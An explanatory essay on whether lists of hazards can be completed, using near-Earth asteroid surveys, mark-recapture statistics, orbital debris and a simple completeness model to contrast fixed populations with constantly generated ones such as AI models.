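# Fixed natural hazards and hazards that humans keep creating: can an inventory be finished?

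## What it takes for a list of hazards to be finished

An inventory of hazards is meant to list every member of some class of dangerous things, such as every large asteroid that comes near the Earth or every chemical on sale in a country. Some inventories come close to completion, while others stay unfinished however hard people work on them. Much of the difference depends on whether new members appear during the search. A near-Earth asteroid has typically followed an orbit that comes close to the Earth's for millions of years, and it will still be there if astronomers need another decade to find it. New AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, keep appearing, so a list that was complete in March would have gaps by October.

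People want such lists because knowing about a hazard early gives them time to act. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can work out years ahead whether it is likely to hit the Earth, and a space agency can use those years to push it aside. NASA showed in 2022 that pushing works, when it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its path. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, says of an undiscovered asteroid that "you can't do anything about it if you don't know it's there". No observatory saw the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 before it arrived, according to the Bulgarian article *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди* ("How to save the Earth from asteroids").

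Asteroids are a favourable case because each catalogue entry includes an orbit, which astronomers can use to predict the asteroid's path. When a new chemical is added to a register, someone still has to test it before anyone can predict what harm it might do.

### Fixed and generated populations

A hazard population is all the members of one class of dangerous things, such as all asteroids wider than 140 metres. Completeness is the share of that population in the inventory, and it relies on an estimate of how many members are still undiscovered. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre and had an estimated 50 left to find, which puts completeness at about 95%.

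A fixed population gains and loses almost no members during a search, while a generated population gains members, from nature or from people, too fast for searchers to ignore. Statisticians make much the same distinction between "closed" and "open" populations.

A set of hazards is fixed only relative to a period of time. Near-Earth asteroids each last between 0.1 and 100 million years before they hit a planet, break up near the Sun or leave the Solar System. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) calculate how often a new one must arrive to replace one that is lost. There are roughly 1,000 near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, with an average lifetime of about 4 million years. If the total holds steady, one new object arrives every 4,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4,000 years. In a thirty-year search, the expected number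 of newcomers is therefore 30 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0075, which means the chance of even one is less than 1%. Astronomers can treat the population as fixed, although it keeps changing over the hundreds of millions of years that a geologist might consider.

A population with a steady total is still not fixed if its members keep being replaced. *No evidence for interstellar planetesimals trapped in the Solar System* (2020) describes long-period comets, which each survive only a few trips around the Sun, while new comets from the distant Oort cloud keep their number level. Over time, more and more of the comets on an old list would no longer exist, even though the total had not changed. The same could happen with a list of products on a market.

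Where a list cannot be finished, governments can use other arrangements. Registration requires makers to enter themselves or their products in an official list. Notification requires people to tell an authority about a new member or event within a set time, but they do not need permission. Licensing forbids anyone from making or selling something until an authority permits it. Monitoring means continuing to observe a population, or its known members, after someone has listed them.

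### Where a hazard comes from is a separate matter

It is easy to slide from "asteroids are natural and we can list them" to "natural hazards are listable and human-made ones aren't". The origin of a population and its rate of growth are different properties, and all four combinations exist:

| | Fixed | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Natural** | Near-Earth asteroids | Influenza strains |
| **Human-made** | A declared weapons stockpile whose production has ended | AI models |

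Influenza is as natural as any asteroid, but the virus mutates and new strains keep appearing. A weapons stockpile is human-made, yet once a state has declared what it holds and stopped production, inspectors have a total that can only shrink, which puts them in a better position than astronomers. New weapons were still being added to that stockpile while the factories were running, so a set of hazards can change from generated to fixed while its origin, natural or human, stays the same.

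A hazard's origin affects who can be required to report it. A law can oblige the maker of a human-made hazard to report it. When a virus mutates naturally, there is no maker to oblige, so a government can at most require doctors and laboratories to report what they see. The two generated populations in the table therefore need different treatment, even though a plain list fails for both.

### Four conditions for finishing a list

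The argument for cataloguing a hazard rests on four conditions.

1. Few members arrive during the search. Industrial chemicals and AI models test this condition, because companies keep making new ones.
2. An entry stays true after someone has written it down. Influenza tests this one, because a description of last year's virus may not fit this year's.
3. Observers can tell members apart and count them. AI models are the hard case, because anyone can copy and alter a model whose trained parameters its developer has published.
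4. Members do not change because they are on the list. New recreational drugs test this, because a chemist can alter a molecule after a law has named it and sell the variant.

Asteroids come close to meeting all four. A declared stockpile is the test of whether a human-made population can meet them too.

Let *U* be the number of members still unknown. If all four conditions hold, every discovery lowers *U* by one and nothing raises it. A search that keeps finding a reasonable share of what remains will therefore push *U* towards zero, and a pause in the search only delays this. New arrivals raise *U* even when nobody is searching. An entry that goes out of date makes a known member unknown again. If observers confuse members, they may enter one twice or merge two into one, and then they no longer know what *U* is. Members that react to being listed are the worst case, because listing a member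 can make its entry useless.

Ecologists met a close relative of this problem when they tried to count wild animals, and their method shows how each failure distorts an estimate of completeness. A researcher catches some animals, marks them and lets them go, then later catches a second batch. The course notes in University of Idaho's *WLF 448* (2008) give the basic relation:

R / C = M / N

Here M is the number of marked animals, C the size of the second catch, R the number of marked animals in that catch, and N the unknown total population. With 100 marked animals and a second catch of 80, of which 20 have marks, N is 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400. The marked animals are in effect a list of the population, and M/N is the fraction it covers, in this case 25%. If most of what a new search finds is already on the list, the list is probably nearly complete.

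*Remarks on the Use of Mark Recapture Methodology* (Nichols, Noon and colleagues, 1981) lists six assumptions that this inference needs, including that the population is closed, that animals do not lose their marks, that observers report every marked animal they recapture, and that marking does not affect later catches. These are close to the four conditions a cataloguer needs to reach a complete count, though ecologists need them to estimate a total.

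Suppose the true population is 400, with 100 marked.

- If 100 newcomers arrive before the second catch, about 20% of that catch will have marks and the estimate will be 500. That is right for the day of the catch and wrong as soon as more arrive.
- If 25 of the marked animals lose their marks, the estimate rises to about 533, although no animal has arrived or left.
- If marked animals learn to avoid traps and become half as easy to catch, the estimate jumps to 700.

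Another assumption is that every animal is equally easy to catch. When this is false, an unfinished list can look finished. Suppose 100 of the 400 animals never enter a trap. After enough trapping, the other 300 are all marked, every new catch consists of marked animals, and the researcher concludes that completeness is 100% when it is really 75%. A better trap may catch the rest, so the list may still be finished. But if the instrument can't detect some members, a long run of finds already on the list is weak evidence that the list is complete.

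No wild population is strictly closed, as Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978) acknowledge in *Statistical inference from capture data on closed animal populations*. They count a population as closed if there are no *unknown* changes to it. A researcher who knows that five animals died in the traps can simply subtract five. Their examples are losses, but the same arithmetic works for additions. If someone reliably reported every birth, births would not make the count wrong. Registration and notification rely on this logic, since they try to make each new arrival known rather than prevent it.

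### An asteroid belt with a builder in it

Suppose astronomers have found all of the roughly 25,000 natural near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres and have stopped searching. Suppose also that someone then starts building asteroids of that size, adding 500 a year that look like the natural ones from a distance. Every entry in the astronomers' catalogue remains correct, but the catalogue is 98% complete after one year, 83% after ten and 50% after fifty.

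The builder could make the new asteroids harder to track. Engines would let them change course, so astronomers could no longer predict their paths from their measured orbits. The builder could also send them out in clusters that separate later, so that astronomers could not count them, or coat them in something dark as soon as astronomers catalogued them.

Under these conditions, a telescope survey would still be useful for the natural asteroids, which astronomers would need to find only once each. The builder knows how many asteroids will be launched next year and where they will go before any telescope can see them, so a government would want the builder to report each launch in advance or get permission for it. Telescopes would still have to run indefinitely, since they would be the only check on a builder who lied or forgot.

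Something like this has already happened in orbit around the Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted more than 300 launches in 2025, which put over 4,000 new payloads into orbit. That is about ten payloads a day, while only a little more than three intact satellites or rocket bodies fall back into the atmosphere each day. According to ESA's *Space Environment Report* (2026), objects in orbit have also broken up unintentionally nearly ten times a year on average over the last two decades. New break-ups added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments in 2024 but comparatively few in 2025.

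Better sensors detect smaller pieces of debris, many of which nobody can trace to a particular satellite or break-up. As a result, the gap between the fragments that observers detect and those they can catalogue with a known origin is growing, as ESA notes.

Objects launched into space also have a register. Under a convention in force since 1976, member states keep national registries of their space objects and pass the information to the United Nations, according to *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a page by the UN's space office, UNOOSA. The UN register includes about 88% of the satellites, probes and other craft launched into Earth orbit or beyond. That share is high for a system that relies on states' own reports, and far above the share of asteroids wider than 140 metres that astronomers have found, which is somewhat under half. But fragments are not launched,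 so they have to be found with radar and telescopes rather than through a launch register.

Ending production makes a weapons stockpile a fixed population, but ending launches would not do the same for orbital debris. ESA expects collisions among objects already in low orbit to keep increasing the amount of debris even if nobody launches anything again. A human-made population therefore becomes fixed only if people stop making new members and the existing members do not multiply by themselves.

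A few human-made objects have also entered the real asteroid catalogue. On 2 January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official records of asteroid discoveries, announced a new near-Earth asteroid, 2018 CN41. Less than 17 hours later it deleted the entry. The object was Elon Musk's Tesla Roadster, still attached to the rocket stage that had sent it into orbit around the Sun in 2018, according to Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025). The center had already added and then removed at least four other spacecraft between 2020 and 2022.

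These are a handful of errors among tens of thousands of entries, and astronomers caught them quickly. But Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, told Astronomy that enough untracked craft could distort the statistics on the threat from asteroids. Operators of satellites near the Earth routinely publish their orbits, but no rule requires public flight plans for craft in deep space, and astronomers cannot work out a craft's current position from its launch record alone. In September 2024 the American Astronomical Society called on US operators to publish the trajectories of their deep-space craft in a public database and keep them up to date. The Minor Planet Center had asked for a single source of that information in 2007, after it mistook the European probe Rosetta for an asteroid.

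## The asteroid survey and why it can approach completion

Stray spacecraft are a nuisance to the people who keep the asteroid catalogue, but nearly all of its entries are real asteroids. Astronomers have worked towards two official goals for the catalogue, each of which was to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids above a certain size.

### Two goals and how they fared

In the 1990s NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre, a goal astronomers call Spaceguard. An asteroid of that size could throw up enough dust to cool the whole planet. Astronomers passed the 90% mark around 2010. *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects* (Granvik and colleagues, 2018) reports that they had found 905 of an estimated 962, or 94%, by January 2018. By August 2025, when NASA counted 874, the share was about 95%.

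The number of known asteroids larger than one kilometre fell from 905 to 874 in those seven years, although astronomers kept discovering more. Astronomers usually estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness, and when they revised the brightness of the known asteroids, many turned out to be slightly fainter than the catalogue had stated. This reduced their estimated sizes, probably putting several dozen below one kilometre.

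Yearly discoveries are better evidence that the search for large asteroids is nearly over. Surveys found 19 kilometre-wide asteroids in 2011 and only four in 2022, because fewer remained to be found. The surveys were not getting worse, since the number of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes they found each year rose from 897 to 3,189 over the same period.

NASA has fallen well short of its goal for smaller asteroids. In 2005 the US Congress told it to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. An asteroid of this size can devastate a region. In August 2025, five years after the deadline, NASA had listed 11,373 of them and estimated that 14,000 remained to be found, so the survey was about 45% complete.

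A 140-metre asteroid reflects about fifty times less light than a kilometre-wide one of the same material, so telescopes can usually detect it only when it passes fairly close to the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of known near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide rose from 10,502 in mid-2023 to 11,186 in January 2025, or roughly 450 a year. Astronomers would need to find about 11,500 more to reach 90% of NASA's estimated total, which would take until around 2050 at this pace. It would probably take longer, since the asteroids that are easiest to find tend to be found first.

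Counts that combine all sizes are more recent but less useful for measuring progress toward either goal. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets. Astronomers had found 2,698 near-Earth objects since the start of the year, a few hundred behind the pace of 2025. Most new finds are small asteroids, and many of those remain undiscovered, so the dip does not mean the survey is nearing completion.

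### Why some sources say 40% and others 45%

In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, told a scientific meeting in Phoenix that about 25,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres orbit near the Earth and that NASA had located about 40% of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) covered the same talk in *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* ("15,000 asteroids that can destroy cities are not monitored, says NASA") and reported that 15,000 were still unidentified. Both reports imply that NASA had found about 10,000, but it had already counted 11,373 six months earlier, so the 40% is probably a rounded or older figure.

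Researchers also disagree about how many asteroids exist, though not about how many have been found. Nugent and colleagues averaged three recent estimates of completeness (38%, 47% and a little over 55%) to get 46%, and from that inferred a total of 22,800. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the near-Earth population, gives a lower total of 20,000, plus or minus 2,000. On that total, the 11,373 known asteroids would be 57% of the population, or between 52% and 63% within the stated uncertainty.

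Part of the trouble is that an ordinary telescope measures reflected sunlight, while both goals are about width. Astronomers convert one to the other with a standard formula:

D = (1,329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

Here D is the diameter in kilometres and p is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. H is the absolute magnitude, which measures how bright the asteroid would look at a standard distance from the Sun and the Earth. Fainter asteroids have higher values of H. Astronomers usually assume an albedo of 0.14, which gives a width of 140 metres for an asteroid with H = 22. But real albedos vary widely. *NEOMOD 3* describes a dark group that peaks near 0.03 and a bright group that peaks near 0.17. At H = 22, a typical dark asteroid would be about 305 metres wide and a typical bright one about 128 metres.

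A count of asteroids brighter than H = 22 therefore excludes some dark ones well over 140 metres and includes some bright ones smaller than that. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because *NEOMOD 3* accounts for albedo and still gives the lower total. Some other figures cover a different range of sizes. The Watchers, a news site about natural hazards, puts completeness at about 30% for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres, a range that includes many too small for the goal set by Congress.

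### Estimating what nobody has seen

All of these percentages need an estimate of the undiscovered asteroids, and astronomers have three main ways to get one.

The simplest way to estimate the number of small asteroids is to extrapolate from the large ones. The number of asteroids wider than D is roughly proportional to D^(−α), where α is a slope that astronomers fit to the data. *Characterizing Subpopulations within the Near Earth Objects with NEOWISE* (2012) used data from an infrared space telescope and found a slope of 1.5, with an uncertainty of 0.2, for asteroids under a kilometre whose orbits come close to the Earth's. If the same slope holds for all near-Earth asteroids, there should be (1,000 / 140)^1.5, or about 19, asteroids wider than 140 metres for each one wider than a kilometre. There are 920 of the large ones, which gives an estimate of about 17,600. But a slope of 1.3 would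 give about 12,000 and a slope of 1.7 about 26,000, so a small error in the slope affects the estimate more than anything else does.

An extrapolation also needs a reliable number to start from. In 2000 William Bottke and colleagues started from the 53 known asteroids in the largest size range. They assumed that these were 80% of the total and so expected about 66. Granvik and colleagues explain that there turned out to be 50, most likely because better measurements moved some of the original 53 out of the size range. The search for asteroids this large was already practically finished in 2000.

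Survey simulation makes better use of a telescope's record to estimate how many asteroids exist, including those it missed. Researchers invent a large population of asteroids with known orbits and sizes, then use the telescope's log of where it pointed each night to work out which ones it would have caught. To be caught, an asteroid has to be inside the picture, bright enough to register, and slow enough that its image doesn't smear into a faint streak. If the simulated telescope catches 60% of the invented asteroids of some type, and the real telescope found 30 of that type, the estimated total for that type is 30 / 0.6 = 50.

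In *NEOMOD*, Nesvorný, Deienno and colleagues (2023) analyzed 4,510 near-Earth objects that the Catalina Sky Survey, a pair of telescopes in Arizona, observed between 2005 and 2012. They examined nearly 250,000 telescope pointings and calculated the chance of detecting an object for each of thousands of combinations of orbit and brightness.

Granvik and colleagues tested their model by fitting a version of it to data from one of the two Catalina telescopes and predicting how many asteroids the other should have detected. The prediction was about 9% too high. When they swapped the telescopes, it was about 8% too low. These errors are small for a count of the whole population, but an error of a few percent matters when only a few percent remain undiscovered. When Nesvorný and colleagues changed their fitting procedure, their estimate of kilometre-wide asteroids rose from 931 to 1,010, a difference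 larger than the 50 that NASA believes are left. *NEOMOD 3* puts the total at 830, plus or minus 60, which is below the 874 that NASA counts as already found. Because the estimates differ this much, the 95% figure for large asteroids is best read as "nearly all".

The third method uses re-detections, much as biologists estimate an animal population by recapturing marked animals. Suppose a new survey detects 150 asteroids and 120 of them are already in the catalogue. If all asteroids are equally easy to see, the catalogue contains about 120 / 150 = 80% of the population. Researchers don't need to know how sensitive the telescope was, because poor sensitivity reduces detections of known and unknown asteroids in the same proportion. Alan Harris and Paul Chodas have used this ratio to produce some of the most widely cited estimates. The ratio becomes unreliable for asteroids much smaller than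 about 70 metres, because surveys re-detect too few of them.

Unfortunately, asteroids are not equally easy to see. Suppose there are 1,000, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard, and earlier surveys have found 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The catalogue then has 570 + 160 = 730 entries, so its true completeness is 73%. A new survey with similar telescopes might see 20% of the easy asteroids and 5% of the hard ones:

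- 120 easy asteroids, of which 114 are already known;
- 20 hard asteroids, of which 8 are already known.

Of the 140 asteroids the new survey detects, 122 were already known, which gives an estimate that 87% of all asteroids have been found. The new survey tends to miss the same asteroids as the old ones, so it mostly detects those already found. A different kind of telescope that detected 20% of both groups would find 120 easy and 80 hard asteroids. Of these 200, 146 would already be known, giving the correct estimate of 73%. Harris and Chodas correct for unequal visibility, but this requires knowing what makes an asteroid hard to find.

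Granvik and colleagues calculate that the large asteroids not yet found mostly have steeply tilted and relatively small orbits. Some of these asteroids take many years to return to a favourable position relative to the Earth, and they may be bright enough to see only when they are in the southern sky, which fewer surveys have covered. For example, 2017 MK8 is nearly two kilometres wide by the usual conversion from brightness, yet nobody noticed it until June 2017.

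Nugent and colleagues think it unlikely that every survey is missing a whole group of asteroids. Astronomers' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s, even as the number of known asteroids has grown enormously. If the early finds had been a very unrepresentative sample, the estimates should have shifted as the search went on. They conclude that the undiscovered asteroids are probably "known unknowns" on the same sorts of orbits as the known ones. They make an exception for objects from other planetary systems, such as 'Oumuamua, discovered in 2017. The argument seems sound for orbits but weaker for numbers, since some of the impact-rate estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

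### How often a new asteroid arrives

Near-Earth asteroids come mostly from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. Sunlight warms a rotating asteroid, which gives off the heat unevenly, and this pushes it very weakly. The push can make a kilometre-wide asteroid drift by about 30 metres a year. After millions of years it may reach a resonance, where its orbital period is a simple fraction of Jupiter's. At the 3:1 resonance, for example, it orbits the Sun three times for every orbit of Jupiter. Jupiter's gravity then pulls on it in a regular pattern, which stretches its orbit until it comes near the Earth's.

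A common rule of thumb is that an asteroid lasts about ten million years after entering near-Earth space. With 25,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, a new one arrives about every 10,000,000 / 25,000 = 400 years. With about 920 wider than a kilometre, a new one of that size arrives about every 11,000 years.

Ten million years is towards the high end of the lifetimes estimated with population models. Granvik and colleagues find average lifetimes of 6 to 11 million years, depending on size. Nesvorný and colleagues find that the lifetime depends heavily on where an asteroid came from, from about 0.4 million years for one resonance in the outer belt to 6.6 million for another at the belt's inner edge.

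When asteroids' lifetimes vary, dividing their number by the average lifetime also underestimates how often new ones arrive. Suppose 500 asteroids last one million years and another 500 last ten million. Their average lifetime is 5.5 million years, which suggests one arrival every 5,500 years. But the short-lived group alone needs a replacement every 2,000 years, and the two groups together need one about every 1,800. The short-lived asteroids account for most of the arrivals, even though they are only half of the population at any time.

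Nesvorný and colleagues also simulated the arrivals directly. They let known main-belt asteroids of about a kilometre or more drift into three resonances and counted those that came near the Earth within 100 million years. The three counts were 11,107, 10,169 and 4,040, a total of about 25,300 arrivals. That is one every 4,000 years, nearly three times as often as the rule of thumb implies. The simulation left out several smaller sources and assumed the fastest plausible drift, which for the 3:1 resonance fitted the observed population better than a slower drift did.

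One arrival every 4,000 years matches the lifetime of about four million years that Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi used in 2021. If the same lifetime held for asteroids wider than 140 metres, one would arrive about every 160 years instead of every 400. Either rate is negligible for the survey, since astronomers find about 450 of these asteroids a year. These calculations all assume that arrivals and losses balance. Granvik and colleagues found good support for that, except perhaps among the very largest asteroids.

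### Small asteroids and comets

The population of small asteroids is just as stable, with only a tiny share replaced each year. But small asteroids are too numerous and too faint to list in full with current telescopes.

| Wider than about | Found | Estimated total | Completeness | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 874 | 924 | 95% | NASA |
| 140 m | 11,373 | 25,400 | 45% | NASA |
| 35 m | about 18,000 | 360,000 | 5% | Nesvorný and colleagues |

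The total number of near-Earth asteroids larger than about ten metres is highly uncertain. *The size distribution of Near Earth Objects larger than 10 meters* (2017) estimates that 7.9 million are brighter than H = 28, a common stand-in for that size. Nesvorný's team estimates 14 million, and Harris and Chodas estimate 36 million. Astronomers know of only about 43,000 near-Earth asteroids of any size, so on any of these estimates they have found well below 1% of those larger than ten metres. Much of the disagreement comes from the smearing of fast-moving asteroids in telescope images. When Nesvorný's team replaced one published correction for smearing with another, their estimate fell from 14 million to 8.9 million.

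For asteroids this small, astronomers can still give a warning shortly before an impact. By mid-2026 they had discovered 12 objects before they hit the Earth, the twelfth being 2026 JN4, according to ESA's *Newsletter July 2026*. Four of the discoveries came in 2024 and none in 2025, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026*. In October 2026 an observatory in France used a telescope only 28 centimetres wide to discover an asteroid one to two metres across that passed 1,130 kilometres above the Earth's surface. This monitoring has to continue for as long as people want the warnings.

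Long-period comets are a more serious exception, because new ones keep replacing the old. A comet from the Oort cloud spends almost all of its time too far from the Sun for any telescope to see, so astronomers can list it only once it is on its way in. Comets on shorter orbits are easier to deal with. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* announced one, P/2026 R2 (Leonard), which goes round the Sun every 22 years and was the first new near-Earth comet in more than two years. Astronomers now know its orbit and can expect it back.

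The asteroid inventory can be finished only for asteroids above a certain size. Better telescopes will lower that size, but long-period comets will still not be a fixed population.

### Keeping the orbits up to date

A catalogued asteroid is of little use if nobody can find it again. In mid-2023, astronomers had observed almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids for less than a week in total. A week covers so little of an orbit that predictions of the asteroid's position soon become vague, and astronomers may have to rediscover it before they can say much about it. This problem dates back to the first known near-Earth object, Lexell's comet, which Charles Messier found in 1770 and astronomers later lost, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2026*.

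Follow-up matters most for objects that might hit the Earth. ESA keeps a risk list of all known objects with a chance of impact above zero, though usually a very small one. The list grew from 1,894 objects at the start of January 2026 to 2,221 at the start of December, because new discoveries begin with uncertain orbits. Further observations usually lower the estimated risk. The asteroid 2025 LK ranked sixth on the list for a possible impact in 2052, until astronomers detected it as a very faint dot with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. That detection cut the estimated chance of impact by a factor of almost 100.

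Radar can do even better, since the echo gives an asteroid's distance to within metres. In March 2021 American radar observations ruled out the last possible impacts by Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide that will pass close to the Earth in 2029. Combined with ordinary telescope data, they reduced the uncertainty in its position at that passage from hundreds of kilometres to a few, according to ESA. Very few radars can do this. On 31 July 2020 observations from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico ruled out seven possible impacts by another asteroid, but a cable failure ended the telescope's operations the following month.

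The asteroid 2024 YR4 drew public attention to the need for follow-up observations. It is well under 140 metres wide, and astronomers had already catalogued it when its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. The Washington Times reports that NASA later reduced that estimate to zero.

The asteroid stayed on the same course while its estimated chance of hitting the Earth changed. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, and the Earth is on that line. The chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 30 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. A rising probability is therefore normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. In February 2026 there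 was still a chance of about 4% that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, and the James Webb Space Telescope was tracking it.

Astronomers have to do this work for each new asteroid, but each one takes less effort over time. Once they have followed an asteroid for several orbits, they can often predict its position for a century. Sunlight or a close pass by a planet may still shift the orbit slightly, so an occasional check is useful, but checking takes far less work than finding the asteroid.

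### What two new telescopes should add

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has a mirror 8.4 metres wide and can photograph the entire southern sky every few nights. That should help it find faint asteroids and those visible mainly from the south. *The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope as a Near-Earth Object Discovery Machine* (2017), which uses the observatory's former name, describes a simulation in which an asteroid counted as discovered only if it appeared in pairs of images on three separate nights within 15 days. This rule helps to link detections into a reliable orbit, but it misses asteroids that are visible only briefly.

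Rubin's early test data contained more than 11,000 previously unknown asteroids, as Samantha Mathewson reports for Space.com in *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*. Only 33 were near-Earth objects, and the great majority were in the main belt. Astronomers expect the observatory's ten-year survey to raise the known share of larger near-Earth objects from about 40% to 70%. ESA's figures do not show a surge in discoveries yet, with 2026 still behind 2025 at the start of December.

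NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected light. A dark asteroid absorbs more sunlight than a bright one and gives it off as heat, so it stands out in the infrared even when it is hard to see from the ground. Heat is also a better guide to size than reflected light, so the mission should help settle how many asteroids are wider than 140 metres. Because the telescope uses a different method, its re-detections of known asteroids will be a more independent check on the existing catalogue.

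NEO Surveyor should find most large asteroids. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) simulated a five-year survey of asteroids that pass close to the Sun and found that completeness would be low at 50 metres but above 90% at a few hundred metres. For all near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, mission planners expect the catalogue to be about 76% complete after five years, if nobody finds any more before launch. A catalogue that is 90% complete looks achievable with Rubin's discoveries added, though probably not before the mid-2030s.

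NEO Surveyor has not launched yet. NASA's inspector general reported in 2025 that funding constraints had delayed the projected launch from 2026 to 2028 and that the estimated cost had risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to The Washington Times. The White House then proposed cutting NASA's budget by a quarter, but Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. As of February, the launch window was 2027 to 2028.

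A two-year delay barely changes the size of the task, but it adds two years in which an undiscovered asteroid could hit. Nugent and colleagues simulated five million near-Earth asteroids over 150 years and found three impacts, which implies one impact by an asteroid wider than 140 metres every 11,000 years. If a little over half of these asteroids are still undiscovered, the chance of an unforeseen impact during the delay is about one in 10,000. Several other recent studies put the impact rate at less than half of Nugent's estimate, which her team treats as rough because it is based on only three simulated impacts.

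## How arrival and search rates set the limit of an inventory

A two-year delay does little harm to an asteroid survey because almost no new asteroids arrive in that time. When members of a hazard population come and go within months, a pause leaves the existing list out of date, and even a continuous search leaves part of the population off the list. A short calculation, not taken from a published study, shows how large that part is.

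### The ceiling on completeness

As before, *U* is the number of members still unknown. Let *N* be the number in the whole population. Four things happen each year:

- A share *r* of all members leaves. This is the removal rate.
- The population grows by a share *g*. Newcomers have to replace the members that left and also supply the growth, so (r + g)N of them arrive.
- Makers register a share *p* of the newcomers at creation. The other (1 − p)(r + g)N join the unknown members.
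- Searchers find a share *s* of the unknown members, and a share *r* of the unknown members leave before anyone finds them.

The yearly change in the number of unknown members is therefore:

change in U = (1 − p)(r + g)N − (s + r)U

The unknown share, U/N, settles when *U* grows exactly as fast as the population, which means that the change in *U* equals gU. Putting gU on the left and collecting terms gives:

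(s + r + g)U = (1 − p)(r + g)N

Completeness is 1 − U/N, so in the long run:

completeness = 1 − (1 − p)(r + g) / (s + r + g)

If nobody registers anything, this simplifies to s / (s + r + g). The list then reaches 50% completeness when the search rate s equals r + g.

These annual rates apply continuously through the year, so they can be greater than 1. A removal rate of 1 means members last a year on average, and a search rate of 2 means searchers take six months on average to find a member that stays.

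| Population | r | s | g | p | Long-run completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | 0.0000001 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 99.9998% |
| Invented fast-changing class | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| The same class, growing | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 54% |
| The same class, growing and mostly registered | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 95% |

The asteroid row uses the rule-of-thumb lifetime of ten million years and assumes that astronomers find 5% of unknown asteroids each year, a little better than the current rate of about 3% for 140-metre asteroids. About two in a million would stay unknown. Among 25,000 asteroids, a new one arrives every 400 years and takes 20 years on average to find, so there is about a 5% chance that one is missing from the list at any given moment. A lifetime of four million years would raise the unknown share to five in a million, which makes no practical difference.

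The gap between a list and its ceiling closes at the rate s + r + g. In a year, the invented, fast-changing class closes 95% of its gap, while the asteroid survey closes only about 5%. Starting from an empty list, searchers of the invented class would reach 63% after a year, compared with the 45% that astronomers have reached after decades. But the invented list would then be near its ceiling, whereas the asteroid catalogue would climb from 45% to 90% in about 34 years and continue to rise.

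### Searching harder, and stopping

More searching raises the limit, but each increase adds less than the one before. In the growing class without registration, doubling the search rate from 2 to 4 raises completeness from 54% to 70%, and doubling the rate again raises completeness to 82%. Reaching 95% by searching alone would require a rate of about 32, at which searchers would find a typical newcomer within 11 or 12 days. Registering 90% of newcomers also brings completeness to 95%, with the search rate still at 2.

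When a search stops, *s* becomes zero and completeness falls to *p*, the share that makers register. Completeness for the unregistered class with a steady total would fall from 67% to 25% in one year and to 9% in two. If astronomers stopped searching for a century, they would probably lose none of the 11,373 catalogued asteroids wider than 140 metres.

If registration stays at 90%, stopping the search lowers completeness only from 95% to 90%. But a maker who knows that nobody is searching has less reason to register. If the registered share dropped to 50%, completeness would be 77% with the search and 50% without it. Officials cannot calculate this share from the register alone, because makers who ignore the duty to register do not appear there. To estimate it, they need to find some members independently and check how many are registered.

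The formula also assumes that someone removes members from the list once they no longer exist. Suppose a class has a steady total of 1,000 members, of which 667 are listed, and members last a year on average. About 667 listed members then disappear each year, and newly found ones replace them. If nobody deletes old entries, after five years the list has 667 live entries and more than 3,000 dead ones, so its length is almost no guide to its completeness.

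Web search engines had both problems in the late 1990s. A search index lists web pages, which people constantly add and remove. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, cite a study which found that popular search engines took up to six months to index a new page and that up to 14% of their links were broken.

### The same percentage of a larger number

A list can stay equally complete while the number of unknown members rises. A growth rate of 0.7 doubles a population about once a year. If the mostly registered class starts with 1,000 members, about 46 are unknown. Five years later it has about 33,000 members and its list is still 95% complete, but about 1,500 are unknown. After little more than three years, the unknowns already outnumber the 459 that would have been missing from the original 1,000 without registration.

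Holding the search rate steady also gets harder, because searchers have to find twice as many members each year. Suppose instead that a fixed staff can find at most 500 a year. As the population grows, those 500 become a shrinking share of the unknown members, and completeness falls towards *p*, just as if the search had stopped.

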